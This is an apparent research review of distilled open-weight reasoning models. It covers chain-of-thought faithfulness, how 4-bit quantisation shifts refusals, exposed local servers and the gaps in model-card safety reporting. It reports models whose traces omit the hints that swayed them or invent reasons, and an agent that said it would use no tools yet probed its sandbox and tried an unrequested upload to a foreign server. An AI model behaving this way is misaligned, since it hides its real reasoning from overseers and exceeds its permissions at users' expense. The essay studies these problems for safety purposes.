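A trace can get a low necessity score even if the model relied on its reasoning. If the trace contains two sufficient arguments, removing a sentence from either one leaves the other intact, so necessity is zero. GPT-5.4's necessity was 0.1% when it judged whether film reviews were positive, and two separate lines of reasoning would be enough to explain that figure. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out redundancy by arguing that it would require at least 1,000 lines, but their inequality sets 1,000 as the maximum.

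Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, built up the trace instead. They added one step at a time and measured the probability that the model gave to its eventual answer:

$$c_i = P(\text{final answer} \mid \text{prompt and first } i \text{ steps})$$

If this probability starts high and stays flat, the answer was probably fixed before the model began writing the trace. If the probability climbs, the trace is moving the model towards the answer.

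### Reading the internal state

Anyone with a model's parameters can also look for its answer in its internal activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's eventual answer from its activations partway through a trace. At the same points, they forced the model to answer immediately and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor to judge whether the text so far had reached a conclusion.

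When the probe can predict the final answer much earlier than the monitor can, the model has settled on an answer but is still writing as if it hadn't. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. In one trace about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's final answer with more than 90% confidence from the start, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's prediction changed around the point where a difference between two versions of the language came up in the trace.

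A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also altered the activations. Its probes predicted the final answer before the trace began, and pushing the activations along the probes' direction changed that answer. In some cases the model then wrote false reasons to support the new answer.

A probe can also just detect information that is already in the text of the trace. Li and colleagues could predict from activations whether a trace contained particular steps of security reasoning, but a classifier that read only the text did about as well.

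### How much the students rely on their traces

Models distilled from R1 change their first answers unusually often. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested the 7B, 8B and 32B distilled models on commonsense, analytical and graduate-level science questions, comparing each model's answer before it wrote a trace with its answer afterwards. The distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases on average, compared with about 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for two other reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B.

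The students' confidence in their final answer also rose as they wrote, often sharply near the end, and many of the changes corrected a mistake. Most instruction-tuned models' confidence stayed flat except on the hardest questions. The researchers suggest that the students learned general problem-solving procedures from R1's traces. They also note that the students had no further training on human preferences. Such training might have rewarded traces for reading well.

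Part of the 65% may come from poor first answers. The students started out much less certain than the other models, and their training always put a trace before the answer, so they had little practice in answering immediately. Instruction-tuned models often matched their final accuracy while changing far fewer answers. A high rate of change therefore shows that a student needs its trace, but not that it reasons better.

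Removing sentences gives a similar result for the larger students. The table shows the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer in Basu and Chakraborty's study.

| Model | Film reviews | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| R1's 32B student | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| R1's 70B student | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| Six small models, 0.8B to 8B (average) | 8% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
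| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Removing almost any sentence from the small models' reasoning left their judgment of a review unchanged, but in mathematics more than half of the sentences affected the answer. A calculation usually needs each of its steps, whereas one word can settle whether a review is positive. The models also saw the original review alongside the remaining sentences, so they could judge it directly.

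Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning makes reasoning steps matter, and they count the 32B and 70B models as examples. But they identify both in their methods section as models distilled from R1. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned these models on R1's traces and did not train them with reinforcement learning. Their results are therefore better evidence that distillation can produce traces the answer depends on.

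### Relying on a trace is not the same as explaining an answer

A reasoning trace can lead a model to its answer and still omit an important cause of that answer. Suppose a student hears that a professor favours option C, then writes an argument for C that never mentions the professor, becoming more confident with each step. The student's answer depends on the argument, because removing it would change the answer. But the student might never have argued for C without hearing the professor's opinion.

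Lewis-Lim and colleagues found this pattern in the 7B and 8B models distilled from R1. They planted a hint, either a professor's opinion or an answer field in fake question data, and kept the cases in which the model switched to the suggested option. They counted a trace as acknowledging the hint only if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer, so a passing mention did not count. In many of the traces that did not acknowledge the hint, the model's confidence in the suggested answer still rose as it wrote. Confidence followed a similar curve in the traces that did acknowledge it.

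The two other reasoning models showed the opposite combination, with traces that explicitly mentioned the hint but had little influence on the answer. The models' confidence in the suggested answer started high and stayed fairly stable, even in those traces.

A test that cuts the trace would therefore rate the students above the other reasoning models, regardless of whether their traces mentioned the hint. Someone who reads a student's trace on a laptop to check its advice may see the steps that produced the advice but no mention of the remark in the prompt that influenced those steps.

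### Smaller students settle on answers later

Smaller students seem to have a smaller gap between what their activations reveal and what appears in their traces. Boppana and colleagues compared R1's four Qwen students, from 1.5B to 32B, with the 671B R1-0528 on MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions. The larger the model, the more accurately a probe of its activations could predict its answer at the start of the trace. For the 1.5B student, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Results for the 7B, 14B and 32B students were largely similar.

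Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that the smaller students' traces are more faithful to their internal beliefs. A simpler explanation is that the questions are harder for the students, which have to work out many MMLU answers that R1-0528 can recall immediately. Difficulty had a similar effect within R1-0528. The researchers measured how much faster the monitor gained accuracy than the probe over the course of the trace. A value near zero means that the trace kept pace with the model's internal state. R1-0528 scored 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

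The researchers left GPQA out of the size comparison because it was too difficult for the smaller models. A fairer comparison would give each model questions that are equally hard for it. R1-0528 is also an exception to the size trend, since its gap on MMLU closed faster than the students' gaps did.

Some parts of a trace seem more trustworthy than others. When R1-0528's probe was at least 90% confident throughout, backtracking, sudden realisations and second thoughts appeared in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the model's other responses. Expressions of doubt therefore tended to accompany real uncertainty. But the researchers found no reliable pattern in whether the doubt came before or after the internal change. They reported this analysis for the large models only.

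### How often models acknowledge a hint

In *Lie to Me*, the widest hint test, Young gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Young lists none of the models as distilled, but several are small enough to run at home. The hints changed 10,276 answers, not counting those changed by one kind of hint that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases.

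A second method, which searched each trace for telltale words and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, put the average at 82.6%. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the trace and the visible answer separately. The last column of the table shows the share of influenced cases in which it found the words only in the trace. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the number used is in brackets.

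| Model | Parameters | Acknowledged (Sonnet) | Acknowledged (words and panel) | In the trace only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685B (37B) | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B (5.1B) | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32B | 81.0% | 71.9% | 88.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196B (11B) | 75.3% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B (37B) | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
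| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230B (10B) | 73.1% | 91.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21B (3B) | 62.8% | 75.1% | 36.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7B | 56.9% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Undisclosed | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |

As graded by Sonnet, the three smallest models acknowledged hints less often than average. But size explained little of the overall variation, and a straight-line fit against the logarithm of active parameters accounted for only 7% of it. QwQ-32B acknowledged hints slightly less often than the 7B OLMo model, and GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest rate although it uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token.

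A lower faithfulness rate doesn't always mean that more influence goes unacknowledged. Hints changed OLMo-3-7B-Think's answer in about 26% of runs and Qwen3.5-27B's in about 45%. Based on these figures and Sonnet's rates, unacknowledged hints changed roughly 11% of the smaller model's answers and 14% of the larger one's.

How often traces acknowledged a hint varied widely with the kind of hint. They acknowledged a claim about the model's own earlier answer in 35.5% of cases and a professor's opinion in 53.9%, compared with 77.7% for a hint about how an automatic grader worked and 79.4% for an answer taken from a database without permission. The last two kinds accounted for 59% of all changed answers, which raised the overall average.

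### What the visible answer leaves out

People often read only a model's final answer, and many applications hide the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young examined 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the model's answer. Words related to the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of these cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who runs one of these models locally would therefore learn much more by reading the trace, but would still miss some cases.

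Many of the omissions probably occurred because the answers were so short. For the models with the highest figures in the last column, the visible answer in most cases was a single letter with no explanation. A case from R1 is more worrying. On a question about diabetes and catheters, its trace included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacterial growth, which supported option B. R1 then chose the hinted option D, and its answer justified that choice with an explanation about diluted urine that was not in the trace.

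The word searches were crude. The word list for a claim about an earlier answer included "consistent", and the list for grader hints included "evaluation". Both words can easily appear in a long trace that never considers the hint. The searches could also miss traces that acknowledge the hint using words not on the list. The 55.4% is therefore reasonable evidence of the direction of the difference between traces and answers, but poor evidence of its size.

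### Why rankings disagree

Much of the disagreement between judges comes from what they count as an acknowledgement. In *Lie to Me*, Young's word search counted any trace that mentioned the professor's belief, while Sonnet judged whether the trace relied on it. For the professor hint, the method that started with a word search gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3%, compared with Sonnet's 53.9%.

The models' relative rankings differed between the two methods, although Young describes them as stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the word search and panel but seventh by Sonnet. In the OLMo family, Sonnet rated the 32B model as more faithful than the 7B model (81.0% against 56.9%), while the word search and panel rated the 7B model as more faithful (80.2% against 71.9%). Depending on which method it chose, a publisher could argue that its smaller model was more or less faithful than its larger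 one.

R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time in *Lie to Me*, compared with 39% in an earlier Anthropic study that used the same six kinds of hint. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the hosted copy of R1.

Models can rank very differently on different types of faithfulness test. GPT-OSS-120B was the second most faithful of Young's 12 models, as judged by Sonnet. Yet removing a sentence from its reasoning almost never changed its verdict on a film review, and changed its mathematics answers only 10.9% of the time. Both results can be right, because a model can acknowledge a hint in its trace without needing any particular sentence to reach its answer. Testers who report a single faithfulness score should therefore state which test, hints and judge produced it.

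### What happens to faithfulness during distillation

No study seems to have compared the faithfulness of a distilled reasoning model with that of its own teacher on safety-relevant tasks. Boppana and colleagues come close by testing both R1 and its students, but they use only general-knowledge questions. The version of R1 they test, R1-0528, is also later than the one used to train those students.

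*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) did test a student alongside its actual teacher. It trained a 3B Llama model on traces from a 7B model distilled from R1, and had both models read 128 of the 7B model's traces. After training, the sentences that received the most weight in the student's attention matched the teacher's more closely. This suggests the student learned some of how its teacher processes a trace. However, the experiment didn't test whether either model's own traces were faithful.

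There is better evidence on how distillation changes the student itself. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, tested a 4B Qwen3 model on questions about scientific papers. They changed one fact in each paper so that it supported a different answer to the same question. For the questions the model had answered correctly from the original paper, they counted how often it kept the old answer after the change.

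| Training | Correct on original papers | Kept the old answer after the change | Claims supported by the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.0% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Final answers only | 50.2% | 23.7% | 67.5% |
| Teacher's traces with correct answers | 51.4% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 35.8% | 57.0% |

Both forms of reasoning distillation made the student slightly more accurate but less responsive to the evidence it was given. Under on-policy distillation, the loss of responsiveness was greatest where the student had already favoured the old answer before training, without seeing the paper. Each model's rate of keeping the old answer is based on a somewhat different set of questions, because each model answered different questions about the original papers correctly. But accuracy on the altered papers also fell, from 44.5% to 42.3% with trace training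 and to 39.2% with on-policy distillation.

This is consistent with the finding that R1's students rely on their traces, because a student can follow its trace closely even when the trace draws on what the student remembers instead of on the document. Xu and colleagues partly corrected the fault by training on pairs of papers that supported different answers, which lowered the share of old answers kept to 25.9%. The study measured only responses to evidence, so it doesn't show whether the student's traces gave the true reasons for its answers.

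Readers may not notice when a model's reasoning traces become less factual. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that distillation made a medical model's answers more accurate but its traces less factual. The amount of cautious wording hardly changed, so readers had no warning of the extra errors.

The missing measurement is a hint test on safety-relevant requests, given to a student, its teacher and its starting model. The requests should be borderline, and the hint should be one that might change the model's decision, such as a claim to be a nurse or a note that the developer allows the request. Each model would need to answer every request many times, with and without the hint, because whether an R1 student refuses can depend on how its trace happens to begin.

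As another invented example, suppose a student complies with a request in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 70 of 100 with it. The hint then accounts for about 50 of the 70 compliant runs, so if the traces are faithful, it should appear as a reason in about 50 of them. If it appears in only 10, most of the hint's influence is missing from the traces. Running the same test on the teacher would show whether the student learned to leave such reasons out or lost a habit of stating them. People would need to check a sample of the judge's labels, since changing the judge reversed the ranking of the two OLMo models.

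## What changes when the model runs on the user's own hardware

Test results for a student model, including those on its refusals and reasoning traces, describe the copy that the tester ran. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that people with laptops and phones usually run a different, 4-bit copy. A third party has often made this copy with a single command, and usually nobody has checked anything beyond its capability.

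Scans of home and cloud servers give some idea of what people run. Ollama is a popular program for running models locally, and some of its users leave it reachable from the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found that 72% of the model copies on such machines were in 4-bit formats and 19% in 16-bit formats. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for Ollama servers daily for a year. R1's 1.5B student was the second most common model they found, and appeared in about 15% of their daily observations of a server. People who expose a server may not be typical, but private laptops are much harder to count.

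### How rounding can tip a refusal

To store a parameter in 4 bits, the software replaces it with the nearest of 16 allowed values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.237 becomes 0.2, an error of −0.037. Each error is small, but rounding changes nearly every parameter in the model.

Whether a model refuses can depend on a narrow gap between two candidate tokens. Let d be the model's score for a refusing first token minus its score for a complying one. If those are the only two candidates, then

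$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Rounding changes each parameter w_i by an error e_i. For small errors, the gap changes by roughly

$$\Delta d \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial d}{\partial w_i}\, e_i$$

where each derivative measures how strongly that parameter affects the gap. The terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel, but something is usually left over.

Suppose the remainder is −0.4. For a clearly dangerous request with a gap of 6, the chance of refusing barely changes, falling from 99.8% to 99.6%. For a borderline request with a gap of 0.2, it falls from 55% to 45%, so software that always picks the likelier token would go from always refusing that request to always complying with it.

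On another request the remainder could be positive, so quantisation can change many individual answers without changing the overall refusal rate. Kaya saw this in 8-bit copies of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Only 7% to 35% of their replies matched the original's token for token, and a judge model gave a different label on 3% to 10% of prompts. The rates of harmful replies moved by about one percentage point at most, which could be chance. One flipped answer is therefore poor evidence that quantisation made a model less safe.

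### Measured effects at 8, 4 and fewer bits

The rounding method seems to matter as much as the number of bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six chat models of up to about 7 billion parameters in several formats. The table shows the largest change in refusal rate, in either direction, that each format caused in any model. Formats whose names begin with Q belong to the GGUF family, which is common on home machines. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose the rounded values.

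| Format | Bits (nominal) | Models tested | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 points |

In 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality score held steady or improved. (The 68 comes from a different refusal measure than the one in the table.) The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, which someone checking only text quality would have approved.

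Q4_K_M, which SentinelLABS found on 48% of hosts, has done much better in tests. Kaya tried it on two models and found no significant change in either. However, Kadadekar's checks rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies.

Kaya did find changes with another 4-bit format, the default in the Apple-oriented software mlx-lm, but they went in opposite directions for two models. When the test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% at 16 bits. Measured with human labels, the increase was 19 points, with a wide margin of error. Llama 3.2 3B, given jailbreak prompts and left to start its own reply, complied with 34.8%, down from 45.0%. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so the drop doesn't make it safer in any useful sense. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in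 either test.

Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect by replacing the real errors with random or shuffled ones. The average effect was close to zero in both models. Reversing the sign of every real error moved both estimates in the opposite direction, as the formula for Δd predicts, although neither reversal was significant by itself. Halving the errors in Llama lowered its rate of compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points but barely changed its ability to predict ordinary text, so a routine quality check would probably miss the change.

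This helps explain why audits disagree. According to Kaya, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) covered 66 quantised variants and found that no method was consistently the safest. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken refusals or strengthen them. If the effect depends on the particular rounding errors, two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently, and you can learn little about one by testing the other.

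*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports the measurements closest to small distilled reasoning models. It covers Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, which are smaller models from the same family as the distilled Qwen3-8B, but its description of the benchmarks doesn't mention reasoning traces. In the table, INT4 is a simpler 4-bit method than AWQ, and lower is better for every figure.

| Model and measure | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ (4-bit) | INT4 |
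|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unsafe requests fulfilled | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, deception rate | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unsafe requests fulfilled | 56.7% | 59.8% | 60.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, incoherent replies | 3.1% | 3.8% | 7.6% | 42.0% |

With 300 prompts per test, the 4B model's rise from 14.7% to 19.0% is 13 extra replies and could be chance. The rise in deception is less likely to be chance. The 1.7B model's jump may be partly a judging error, because 42% of its INT4 replies were repetitive text and the judge may have counted some of that as compliance. A user would notice that the 1.7B model had broken down. The 4B model is more worrying because it still followed instructions well.

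Researchers don't seem to have published refusal rates for quantised copies of R1's students. I expect borderline requests to be the weak point, since the 8B student's decision often settled in its opening sentence. A long trace might make refusals less reliable by adding more tokens that rounding can change, or more reliable by giving the model more chances to recognise the harm. For now, it is sensible to follow Kaya's recommendation to use 8 bits where memory allows and to test each 4-bit copy against its original. A hobbyist like rico03 would have to run that test on every compressed version.

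### The template and the system prompt

The local program also wraps each message in a chat template and may add a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The model's publisher can't control either one once the file is on the user's computer.

Changing the chat template alone can make a model that tested well less safe. Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma student complied with about twice as many harmful requests without the chat markers as with them. Smaller differences can also matter, such as the date in Llama's template, which Kaya had to hold constant to make runs comparable.

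Some owners deliberately tell the model to ignore its safety guardrails. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard system prompts that did this. That is a tiny share of the hosts it saw, but the count may be low because it could read only the prompts that servers exposed. Owners can also remove refusals from open weights. Good test results therefore offer little protection against a determined owner, and matter most for people who run the model without changing it.

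### No filter, no log and no recall

A company that hosts a model can block an answer, suspend an account or study what went wrong. DeepSeek's filter, for example, stopped most of the jailbreaks that worked on R1 without it. SentinelLABS notes that these controls largely don't exist for models that people download. A user can add a filter, but it takes memory and effort, and people use small models mainly to save both.

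The missing logs also affect testing. When a hosted model gives someone dangerous medical advice, the company has a record it could learn from, while the publisher of a downloaded model may never hear about it. This is good for the user's privacy, which is why many people choose local models, but it means that failures after release do little to improve the next test.

A publisher also cannot replace a faulty copy on a user's machine. The user has to update it, and research by Xu and colleagues suggests that people rarely update voluntarily. For five security flaws in Ollama, they tracked the internet addresses running a version older than the fix. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% of them had upgraded in place, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Some owners may have upgraded and returned at a new address, so the true upgrade rate is probably higher. Still, the most common version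 across the whole year was 0.1.33, from 2024.

Those figures are for the program, not the models. I see no reason to expect people to replace models faster, since an old model file keeps working and its users may not find out that a safer one exists. A safety fix to R1's 7B student would help people who download it afterwards, but most existing copies would stay unchanged.

### Servers open to the internet

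A normal installation of Ollama accepts requests only from the same computer. Its official Docker package, which runs the program in a container, accepts them from other machines, and many tutorials include a step that makes a normal installation do the same. Ollama has no built-in password. If no firewall blocks access, a stranger can use, add or delete models, so the owner may not know which model is answering.

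There seem to be between 10,000 and 25,000 open servers at any one time, but published counts vary widely. Xu and colleagues found 152,137 addresses over the year but only 16,059 on the last day, 13 February 2026. SentinelLABS and Censys counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days. Such totals can count a machine several times if its address changes, and half of the addresses in the year-long study were visible for five days or fewer. Censys' *Ollama Drama* also excluded probable honeypots (decoys set up to attract attackers), which left about 10,600 machines. In April 2026, insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, reported about 25,000.

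Attackers are looking for these machines. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that decoy AI servers run by the security firm GreyNoise logged 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Analysts thought most of the activity was reconnaissance.

A local model is more dangerous when it can use tools to run code or reach other systems. In the SentinelLABS study, 48% of hosts advertised support for tools, and 26% had "thinking" models. Fewer hosts may have had tools connected, since the 48% reflects only what the models support. Where tools are connected, an attacker doesn't need to reach the server directly, because a prompt injection hidden in a document can be enough. The 70B model distilled from R1 often followed the prompt injections that Zhou and colleagues tried.

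### The Qwen model and the server in Beijing

An agent can also do something nobody asked for. On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, about a test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The task was to write a rule to detect malicious downloads, and it came from a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's work.

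*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8 wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but it went on to list the files in a temporary folder, check which transfer programs were installed and read the machine's network settings. Then it tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet. On a developer's laptop, Cohere wrote, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed".

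Cohere put the rate at fewer than one call in 100,000, and a second run of the same prompt produced a correct rule. To look for a trigger, Cohere gave the model the start of the command it had written and sampled hundreds of completions. Between 23% and 36% of them included an address that cloud servers use to fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option for saving a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Cohere had already steered the model most of the way toward these results, so the percentages aren't rates for normal use. Cohere says the model made the original upload attempt without this steering.

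Cohere couldn't tell whether the model's attempt to upload a file was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers cited in Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) thought it was more likely left over from training. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) explains that developers train agents in thousands of simulated tasks and reward them for success. If many of those simulators saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said the company had seen its own models learn strange behaviours in training simulators.

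The published evidence is thin. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a German report, lists the objections:

- Cohere released one trace of the incident, which ends before the result of the upload.
- Its script for reproducing the behaviour only continues text from a point just before the web address.
- The addresses the model wrote also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders.
- Nobody had run the same test on comparable models.
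- The news site VentureBeat looked for the bucket and found nothing, though it may have existed earlier.

Cohere also has a commercial interest. Its post promoted its own models, which it sells to governments. Governments may buy more of them if they come to distrust free Chinese models. Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register when KIberblick published its report.

I find the training explanation more convincing. A rare upload of a placeholder string would be a strange way to steal data, and the mixed list of addresses looks more like a bad habit than a plan. But the cause matters little to someone running the agent if the next upload contains a real file. The incident also shows that monitoring an agent's reasoning trace alone is not enough, because the trace didn't match the tool calls.

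Little of this applies directly to small distilled models. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters in its main model and another 51 billion in an embedding table, although it activates only 6 billion at a time. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, ran heavily compressed copies of 72.5 and 78.9 GB on a DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, so people can run the model locally, but not on an ordinary gaming card. It is unclear whether Alibaba distilled it. The difficulty of finding such a rare fault in a test does carry over to smaller models.

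### How many calls it takes to see a rare fault

If a fault occurs with probability p on each independent call, the chance of seeing it at least once in n calls is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

At one event per 100,000 calls, that comes to about 300,000 calls. Smaller tests will usually miss it:

| Independent calls | Chance of seeing at least one event |
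|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

DeepSeek-AI's main safety test of R1 used 1,120 prompts. A test of that size would have about a 1% chance of catching a fault this rare. Even if it found no faults, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.27%, or one in 370.

Even 300,000 calls may be too few, because Cohere's rate was "fewer than" one in 100,000 and the real figure could be lower. The calls also have to be independent and resemble what users do. Running one prompt 300,000 times would be almost useless for finding a fault that appears only in certain security tasks.

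Users can reach these numbers through ordinary use. If an agent makes 200 calls a day and each carries a risk of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one event within a year is about 52%. Cohere's upper figure is 100 events across 10 million calls a week.

A company can feasibly run the test. At 500 tokens per call and 100 tokens per second, 300,000 calls would take one machine about 17 days, and a company can split them across many machines. An individual publisher probably won't run it for every quantised file. The owner can guard against uploads more easily by following KIberblick's recommendation to block an agent's outgoing connections by default, allow only the addresses its task needs, and log every tool call, including the blocked ones. A model used purely for chat, with no tools or network access, can't upload anything.

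## What publishers report about safety tests

Few people who download a small reasoning model will test it themselves, and finding a rare fault can take hundreds of thousands of calls. Most rely on what the publisher has written, usually in the model card. Researchers who audit these cards give very different figures for how many cover safety, mainly because they count different things.

### Audits of model cards

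Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card and 425 (85.0%) stated a licence. They found what they call safety-specific fields for 376 models (75.2%) and an acceptable-use policy for 106 (21.2%).

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated 100 Hugging Face model cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, mentioned only or absent. About 65% of the cards covered safety evaluation, but rarely in depth. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and performance.

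*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the lowest figure. A program that extracts documentation from model pages found a safety-risk assessment for 9,555 (9.8%) of 97,940 models, all with more than 100 downloads.

| Audit | Models | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded | Search for safety keywords | 75.2% had safety-specific fields |
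| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 of various types and sizes | Each topic rated for depth | About 65% covered safety evaluation |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | Automatic extraction | 9.8% had a safety-risk assessment |

None of these samples is limited to small, distilled or reasoning models, and both the highest and the lowest figures have obvious problems.

The 75.2% figure seems to come from a keyword search, and some of the keywords are very broad. The two categories Chae and colleagues found most often were information security (288 models) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256 models). The search terms for both include forms of the word "capabilities", which publishers constantly use to praise a model. A card that mentions synthetic training data would count towards abusive content, and one that mentions a software environment would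 count towards environmental impact.

The 9.8% figure is probably too low, because the program evidently misses a lot of what publishers write. It found no statement of intended use and no performance metric for any of the 97,940 models, although Mamirov and colleagues found performance results in more than nine cards out of ten.

Comparisons within that audit are more reliable than its totals, because the same program processed every model. Among text-generation models, 26.4% of those with a linked paper and a named dataset had a safety-risk assessment, compared with 4.8% of those with neither. Publishers who document their work carefully in other ways are therefore more likely to discuss safety, although the program found no assessment for most of their models.

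Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models on how much their developers disclose, using three language models that voted on each item. Leading developers such as Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, and smaller ones scored between 40% and 65%. Safety evaluation accounts for 25 of the 100 points, but refusals and red-teaming results are worth only one point each. A developer could publish nothing about either and still score 98, so a high score is weak evidence that anyone red-teamed the model.

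### Keywords, scores and red teams

A model card can contain four kinds of evidence about safety, and audits often count them together.

| In the model card | What a reader can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A safety keyword | The publisher wrote about the subject | Whether anyone ran a test |
| A benchmark score | How the model answered a fixed set of prompts | How it responds to someone who changes approach after a refusal |
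| Internal red-teaming | What the publisher's own staff found when they attacked the model | What they missed or left out |
| Outside red-teaming | What people from other organisations found | Whether they had enough time, access and freedom to publish |

Distilled models can do much better on a safety benchmark than they do under attack. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained the 7B model distilled from R1 on R1's ordinary safe responses. It then gave far fewer harmful answers to plain requests, but PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, still succeeded more than half the time. A publisher who reported only the first result would be accurate but would give readers far too much confidence in the model.

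Outside red-teaming is useful even when the publisher's staff are skilled and honest, because people who built a model tend to look for the faults they expect and have a commercial or personal stake in the result. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this problem with self-reported documentation and hope that outside audits and checks by hosting platforms will make selective reporting harder.

Their proposed safety card separates these kinds of evidence. Developers would report whether the red team was internal, external or mixed, how many people took part, and which findings they acted on. For refusals, they would give the size of the test set, the judge and the date. The questions about whether the developer tested safety after distillation and compared the result with the starting model would be especially useful for a distilled student.

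The template makes benchmark scores optional, on the principle that readers most need to know where a model and its safety training came from. That priority is doubtful for distilled models. Knowing the origin of the six models distilled from R1 would not have told a user which one to choose. All six had the same teacher model and training data, but their rates of harmful answers in China Unicom's Chinese-language test ranged from 0.9% to 7.1%.

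### What a published score leaves out

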